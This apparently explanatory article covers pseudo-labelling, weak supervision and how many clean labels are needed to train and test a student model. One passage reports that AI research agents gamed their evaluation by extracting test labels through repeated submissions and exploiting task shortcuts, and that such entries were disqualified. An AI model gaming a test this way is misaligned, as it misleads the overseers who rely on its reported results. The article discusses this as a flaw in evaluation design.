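For example, the teacher might label two reviews positive when the student gives each a starting probability of 0.3 of being positive. If the clues suggest that the teacher is reliable on the first review, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, and the label stays positive. If the teacher is less reliable on the second, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.18/0.53, or 0.34, and the label becomes negative. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and its new predictions help to re-estimate the error rates. This cycle runs twice.

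This method works only if the student's initial predictions contain information that the teacher lacks. If both models misread a sarcastic review as positive, and the student initially gives the positive label a probability of 0.8, the reliable teacher's matching label raises that probability to 0.95.

**Overlap density** scores each label on four signals:

- whether a simple classifier can predict it from the student's representation, when trained on other examples
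- how many neighbors share it
- how close those neighbors are
- whether the teacher was moderately confident, ideally with a probability of about 0.89 for its answer

The method keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples, balanced by class. It favors moderate confidence to avoid examples that are too easy or too uncertain. But if the teacher consistently mislabels sarcastic reviews and those reviews are close together, the wrong labels score well because they are predictable and match the labels of neighboring reviews.

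The method shares its name with Shin and colleagues' measure of how many examples combine easy and hard patterns, but it finds something different. Shin and colleagues also used their measure to decide where to collect unlabeled text. Their algorithm samples every source once, then repeatedly samples the source with the highest estimated overlap plus a bonus for sources it has tried less often. An owner could use this to choose between two film forums before labeling anything.

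### How far the agents' results carry over

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' chat-preference methods to two new tasks, checking math answers and checking code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code result is still about twice what the researchers achieved with their own tuning. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code.

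The EM posterior method also gave little benefit at a larger scale. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, its best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. With a starting probability of 0.5, the corrected probability is t/(t + f), which stays above 0.5 whenever the teacher does better than chance, so the method can make a label less certain but can't reverse it. The researchers asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect a better way of asking would have produced stronger preferences.

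The high scores on chat preferences are also hard to interpret, because the agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the score each time. They could therefore use the test to choose between methods and even between random seeds. Suppose 150 equally good methods each receive a PGR with a random error of 0.05. The highest PGR would be about 0.13 too high on average. That is too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but more than enough to reverse the order of the EM posterior method and overlap density.

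Some agents went further and extracted the test labels by changing the prediction for one example, submitting again and seeing whether the PGR went up. Others found shortcuts in the new tasks, such as running the code to see whether it worked, or noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten for the whole search, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. The best method's 0.94 on math is therefore stronger evidence for it than its 0.97 on the data used to develop it.

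An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, addressed several of these weaknesses, but on different problems. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behavior, they optimized three to five benchmarks without seeing the test examples or an additional hidden benchmark. The top method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The results make it more plausible that agents can find methods that generalize, but the study did not retest the methods for pseudo-labels.

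Methods designed by people have trouble generalizing too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained students to predict preferences from a weak teacher's labels and also tested them on other preference data. On data like the training set, existing methods often did nearly as well as training on clean labels, but they were fragile on other data. The paper proposes keeping the student's representations close to those it had before fine-tuning, which gave the most balanced results across both kinds of data.

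## How many clean labels the method needs

A project that trains on pseudo-labels can still depend on clean ones. The owner of the film website might use clean labels to choose a prompt and training settings, to decide when to stop training, and to train the student. The owner also needs some to check whether the student is more accurate than its teacher.

Clean labels that have been used to train or choose a student no longer give a fair check of its accuracy. Suppose the owner trains ten students that are all 83% accurate, scores them on the same 200 reviews and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will typically be two to four points too high by luck alone, depending on how much the students' mistakes overlap.

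### Clean labels in methods that seem not to need them

A study can use many more clean labels than its student trains on. Chung and Chen combine a few clean labels with many zero-shot pseudo-labels, but they pick the best version of each model with a validation set, a separate collection of labeled examples. The validation sets for their four text datasets contain 10,000 to 50,000 examples.

In their study of cybersecurity tweets, Kurniawan and colleagues paid less than $0.70 in API charges for the whole labeling workflow. That figure doesn't include the human work of labeling the 1,000 tweets they first used to compare three possible teachers.

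Some methods use clean labels inside the training loop. In Meta Self-Refinement (Zhu et al., 2022), a copy of the student takes one training step toward the teacher's labels. The method then adjusts the teacher to lower the copy's loss on clean validation examples, and repeats both steps throughout training. The clean validation sets ranged from 189 examples for Yorùbá news to 12,000 for AG News.

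When to stop training is an especially easy choice to overlook. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that most studies of noisy labels report either the best test accuracy at any point in training or the average over the last few passes through the data. Finding the best point requires the test labels, so someone without them can't count on reaching that accuracy.

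Some methods choose a stopping time without clean labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how much the student's predictions on its training set change during training. The changes are typically smallest just before the student starts to fit many wrong labels, so their method stops there.

A rule like this may not suit every dataset. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested another label-free signal on images of handwritten digits with artificially corrupted labels. The signal is low when the network's predictions are evenly spread over the classes or completely certain, and higher in between. Stopping training at the signal's peak worked about as well as established rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but much worse at 60%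 or more. It also did worse than the other rules when the errors followed a pattern in which each wrong label was the next digit up. Someone who doesn't know the error rate or pattern in their dataset can't tell whether to trust the rule.

### What happens without clean validation labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, measured how much weak supervision depends on clean validation labels. They used eight English datasets from the WRENCH benchmark, where the pseudo-labels come mostly from simple rules, and trained RoBERTa students in five ways:

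- ordinary fine-tuning on the pseudo-labels
- L2R, which gives each pseudo-label a weight, chosen to improve results on clean examples
- MLC, which uses clean examples to learn how to correct the pseudo-labels
- BOND and COSINE, two forms of self-training

They chose the settings and stopping times with clean validation labels, with the rules' labels for the same validation examples, or with no validation data at all. Without validation data, they picked five sets of settings at random and left out L2R and MLC, which need it to run.

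All five methods beat the rules on average when clean labels were used for validation. When the rules' labels were used instead, the methods barely beat the rules, and the students were no better than students with random settings. The group's results from the year before also relied on clean validation data.

This is partly because the student's advantage can be temporary. Early in training, ordinary RoBERTa, pretrained on about 100 billion words, matched the true labels better than the rules' labels. Later, its predictions moved closer to the rules' labels. Stopping training in time preserves the gain, but a validation set labeled by the rules favors the later, worse student. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words fitted the rules' labels faster and struggled to outperform the rules at any point.

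Model selection takes few clean labels. In most cases, a handful was enough for the student to outperform the labeling rules, and the benefit leveled off at about 30 labels per class, or 200 labeled sentences for named-entity recognition.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the clean labels used for validation would be better used for training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean examples alone, with fixed settings and no pseudo-labels, and compared it with COSINE, which used the same examples for validation. With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE was better. With 10 per class, training on the clean examples with LoRA (a small add-on to the model) was better on three of the four text classification datasets. Beating COSINE at identifying relations took 10 to 20 examples per class. For finding names, 50 clean sentences were enough on one dataset and 400 on the other, which is only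 0.3% as many sentences as COSINE trained on.

They also trained the student on the pseudo-labels and then continued training it on the clean ones. After this second stage, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as or better than COSINE and L2R.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues later repeated these experiments for *Stronger Than You Think*. The table shows their scores in percent. The students in the "pseudo" columns used the clean labels only to decide when to stop training.

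| Dataset | 5 per class: clean | 5 per class: pseudo | 5 per class: pseudo, then clean | 50 per class: clean | 50 per class: pseudo | 50 per class: pseudo, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
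| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

Adding the pseudo-labels improved results by about 14 points on average with five clean examples per class, but by less than two with 50. SemEval doesn't have enough clean validation examples for 50 per class, so its right-hand columns use about 20.

Clean examples were most useful when they contradicted the rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose labels matched the rules' labels. The two-stage student did best when about half matched, and substantially worse when more than 70% did. If the website's teacher is 83% accurate, about 83% of a random sample of clean labels will match the teacher's, so it might help to train on a larger share of examples that the teacher got wrong. The owner couldn't then use those examples for testing.

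A good zero-shot model is a much stronger teacher than these rules. The rules' labels for IMDb were only 71% accurate, while the entailment models that Gera and colleagues used were over 90% accurate on film reviews before any self-training. A student trained on 100 clean reviews was 86.8% accurate, so it would have been worse than those models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither pseudo-labels from language models nor languages that lack a good pretrained model.

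### Crossover points and harder tasks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that weak supervision seemed so ineffective because the tasks were too easy and some of the rules were poor. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, uses the harder tasks described earlier, and they wrote or improved the rules for several of those tasks.

Methods can be compared by their crossover points. The crossover point is the number of clean labels at which a student trained only on those labels becomes as accurate as the best student that also uses pseudo-labels. With few clean labels, the student that also uses pseudo-labels is usually more accurate. A crossover at 150 means that pseudo-labels stop being useful once there are 150 clean labels.

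On four of six older datasets, the crossover came at fewer than 200 clean labels, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues. On two of the new datasets, it came at more than 1,000. Banking77 contains customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 types, and Amazon31 contains product reviews, sorted into 31 categories. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Clean labels | Clean labels per class | Clean only | Pseudo, then clean |
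|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 63 | 0.8 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| | 125 | 1.6 | 37.8 | 66.7 |
| | 250 | 3.2 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| | 500 | 6.5 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| | 726 | 23 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| | 2,903 | 94 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. On Banking77, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, and Zhu and colleagues found that clean-only training catches up at about 10 to 20 per class. On Amazon31, the pseudo-labels still helped with 187 clean labels per class, but the gain was already under one point at 1,451 labels in total, so the point where clean-only training catches up doesn't show how much the pseudo-labels help before then.

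The case for pseudo-labels is stronger on the contract-terms dataset, where the two-stage student was still far ahead of the clean-only student even when both used all 200 clean labels. One class is so common that a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 examples from the other eight classes combined. Finding more examples of the rarer classes would mean reading hundreds of ordinary clauses.

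Better rules also raise the crossover. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues improved the rules for ChemProt, the task on chemicals and proteins, its crossover rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600, measured by F1. Rules can also be reused across languages more easily than clean labels can. They translated Chinese and Japanese voice commands into English, applied existing English rules, and got crossovers above 1,000 clean labels.

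The crossover points don't include the clean labels that people used to write the rules. For Banking77 and Amazon31, the rule writers used about 250 labeled examples. On Banking77, a student trained with the rules and 250 clean labels scored 75.2%, the same as a student trained with 500 clean labels and no rules. Counting the rule writers' examples would therefore cancel the rules' advantage at that point. A prompted teacher avoids this problem only if nobody uses clean labels to choose or refine its prompt.

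In the tweet study, where the teacher was the language model Llama-3.3-70B, students trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than students trained on the same number of machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Fewer than 1,497 clean labels are therefore enough to match training on these pseudo-labels alone.

### Dividing a budget between clean and pseudo-labels

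*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compares mixes of clean and cheap labels at different budgets. In its main example, a clean label costs $1 and a label from a small language model costs 10 cents. The student, Llama 3 8B, trains on the cheap labels first and then on the clean ones. The budget also covers the labels used to decide when to stop training. The table shows the best mix found for each budget, averaged over three two-class tasks.

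| Budget | Best share of pseudo-labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% |
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

On a very small budget, only pseudo-labels are cheap enough to buy in the numbers needed to train the student. At $257, the best mix is about 1,200 pseudo-labels and 135 clean labels, because more pseudo-labels would improve the student little. When the budget is large enough to train fully on clean labels, pseudo-labels no longer help.

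These prices leave out the large cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that supplied the cheap labels. Because that model was trained on correct labels, the experiment doesn't show how well the mix would work with a zero-shot teacher.

More capable students needed fewer clean labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 clean examples brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while even 1,024 didn't reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4o-mini, ten examples were enough for 92% accuracy, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which pseudo-labels were worth buying. Those models are from 2024, and the trend suggests that pseudo-labels help a current large student less than a small one.

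### Adding a few clean labels to many pseudo-labels

The simplest way to combine clean and pseudo-labels is to put them in one training set. But with 200 clean labels and 49,000 pseudo-labels, the clean ones make up only 0.4% of the loss, so they can hardly correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

Doubly robust self-training, an earlier method that Chung and Chen use for comparison, gives the clean labels more influence. Its loss adds and subtracts three averages:

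(loss on the clean labels) − (loss on the teacher's labels for the same examples) + (loss on the teacher's labels for all examples)

If the teacher is right on every clean example, the two averages over the clean examples cancel, and the student trains on the whole collection as usual. If the teacher is often wrong, the subtraction removes the effect of its mistakes, because the two averages that use the teacher's labels estimate the same quantity. They cancel on average over many random samples of clean examples, so the student trains toward the clean labels. But with few clean examples, the estimate of the teacher's mistakes can be very noisy.

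Chung and Chen's own method keeps the clean labels and the teacher's pseudo-labels apart. The student has one shared network with two output layers. One layer learns the task from the clean labels and ordinary semi-supervised training, and the other learns to predict the teacher's labels. The pseudo-labels help shape the shared features, but they never directly train the layer that gives the final answer. Across eight datasets of text, images and sound, the method cut errors by up to 56% compared with standard semi-supervised methods, though Chung and Chen report the best of four settings for each experiment.

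A few clean labels can also improve the teacher. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels probably helped because written guidelines don't specify exactly where people draw the line between grades. The choice of passages to label mattered more than the number. For the film website, labeling a few borderline reviews might clarify what counts as positive better than labeling dozens of obvious ones.

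*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) replaced human training data with model-generated examples in fact-checking and question-answering tasks. Replacing up to 90% of the human data made little difference, but replacing the last 10% made results much worse. The model wrote the examples as well as the labels, so this is only indirect evidence about pseudo-labels on real text.

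### Why unlabeled text can't settle whether the student improved

Li and Cai prove that, at least for linear students and squared error, even unlimited unlabeled text can't in general show whether the student has beaten its teacher. The owner may therefore still need clean labels to check.

Let y be a review's true rating, g the teacher's rating and s the student's. The amount by which the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's is

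(g − y)² − (s − y)² = g² − s² − 2y(g − s)

The owner can calculate g² − s² for any number of unlabeled reviews, but the final term depends on the true rating, which those reviews lack.

In Li and Cai's example, each review has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Ratings are measured from the average, so they can be negative. The table shows the weight of each feature in each rating.

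| | u | z | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rating | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's rating | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True rating in world A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| True rating in world B | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Because the features are independent, a model's mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the true ones.

- In world A, the teacher's error is 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 and the student's is 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25, a gain of −1.
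- In world B, the teacher's error is 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 and the student's is 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25, a gain of 3.

The reviews, the teacher's labels and the student are identical in both worlds. The owner can see that the student doesn't use v, but not whether v was the part the teacher got right (world A) or part of the teacher's error (world B).

The teacher does unusually badly in both worlds, where giving every review the average rating would produce an error of only 1.25. But the problem also arises with better teachers. Suppose a teacher's ratings are 2u + v, so the student predicts 2u. If the true ratings are also 2u + v, the teacher is perfect and the student has an error of 1. If the true ratings are 2u, the student is perfect and the teacher has an error of 1.

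The owner can get the missing term from clean labels. In the original example, g − s is v, so the term is the average of y times v. This product is 0.5 or 1.5 for every review in world A, and −0.5 or −1.5 for every review in world B. If these were the only two possibilities, a single clean label would tell the owner which world is the real one.

Real ratings are noisier and allow many more possibilities, so the owner has to average over more reviews. Li and Cai show that the number needed to find out whether the gain is positive or negative grows in proportion to

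(σ² / γ²) · log(1/δ)

where σ is the amount of noise, γ is how far the gain is from zero, and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many clean labels. The size of the student doesn't matter.

Comparing several students or teachers at once can take more labels, depending on how different the comparisons are. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting every sign right 90% of the time took about 100 to 110 clean labels when the comparisons were all copies of one another, whether there were 2 or 256. When the comparisons were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 and 749 for 256.

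### Testing a student on 200 reviews

For classification, the comparison depends only on the reviews where the teacher and student disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of these reviews. If they were equally accurate overall, each would have a 50% chance of being right on any given disagreement.

The owner can therefore test the student like this:

1. Take 200 random reviews with clean labels that played no part in choosing or training either model.
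2. Set aside the reviews on which the teacher and student agree.
3. Among the rest, count how often the student is right and how often the teacher is.
4. Work out how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. Suppose the two models disagree on 30 of the 200 reviews, and the student is right on 22 and the teacher on 8. The student is ahead by 14 reviews, or 7 percentage points. Thirty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 only 1.6% of the time, so this is good evidence that the student is better. With a split of 18 to 12, the student would be 3 points ahead, but a coin would give a split at least that uneven 36% of the time.

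The table shows the smallest lead that coin flips would produce less than 5% of the time, and roughly how large the true gain must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

| Disagreements in 200 reviews | Smallest convincing split | Measured gain | True gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 4 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 6 points | 7.5 points |
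| 40 | 27 to 13 | 7 points | 9 points |

The right-hand column comes from a rule of thumb. If the models disagree on a share d of reviews and the test has n clean labels, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.8 · √(d/n). With d at 15%, a test on all 1,000 of the owner's clean labels could detect a gain of about 3.5 points. Detecting a gain of one point would take about 12,000 labels.

Testing both models on the same reviews also makes smaller gains detectable. If the owner tested an 83%-accurate teacher on 200 reviews and the student on a different 200, the test could detect only gains of about 10 points or more.

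The owner can save labels by having people label only a random sample of the reviews on which the two models disagree. Finding these disagreements takes little compute, since it only requires running both models on fresh unlabeled reviews. If the models disagree on 15% of reviews, 200 labels used this way can detect a gain as small as about 3 points, instead of 7.5. However, these labels can't be used to measure either model's overall accuracy, because they leave out the reviews on which the models agree.

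With more than two classes, the teacher and student can disagree and both be wrong. Those reviews count equally against both models, so the owner can set them aside along with the ones where the models agree.

A random sample of 200 reviews would include only about four sarcastic ones. To find out whether the student has become worse at classifying them, the owner would have to collect and label sarcastic reviews separately.

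### Using another model to check the student

Another language model could act as a judge and replace some of the clean test labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, even the best correction for the judge's errors can at most halve the number of clean labels needed. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

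The judge's errors need correcting because they may favor some models over others. Goel and colleagues found that language models grading answers favored models similar to themselves. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small set of clean labels. It then uses the judge's labels for a much larger set in a test that limits the chance of approving a model that isn't good enough.

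*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no clean labels. It estimates the error rates of at least three imperfect labelers from their answers, much as a label model does, but allows the rates to depend on features of the text, such as its difficulty. The labelers' errors must still be independent given those features. When that is doubtful, as with several prompts to one language model, the paper recommends collecting clean labels if possible.
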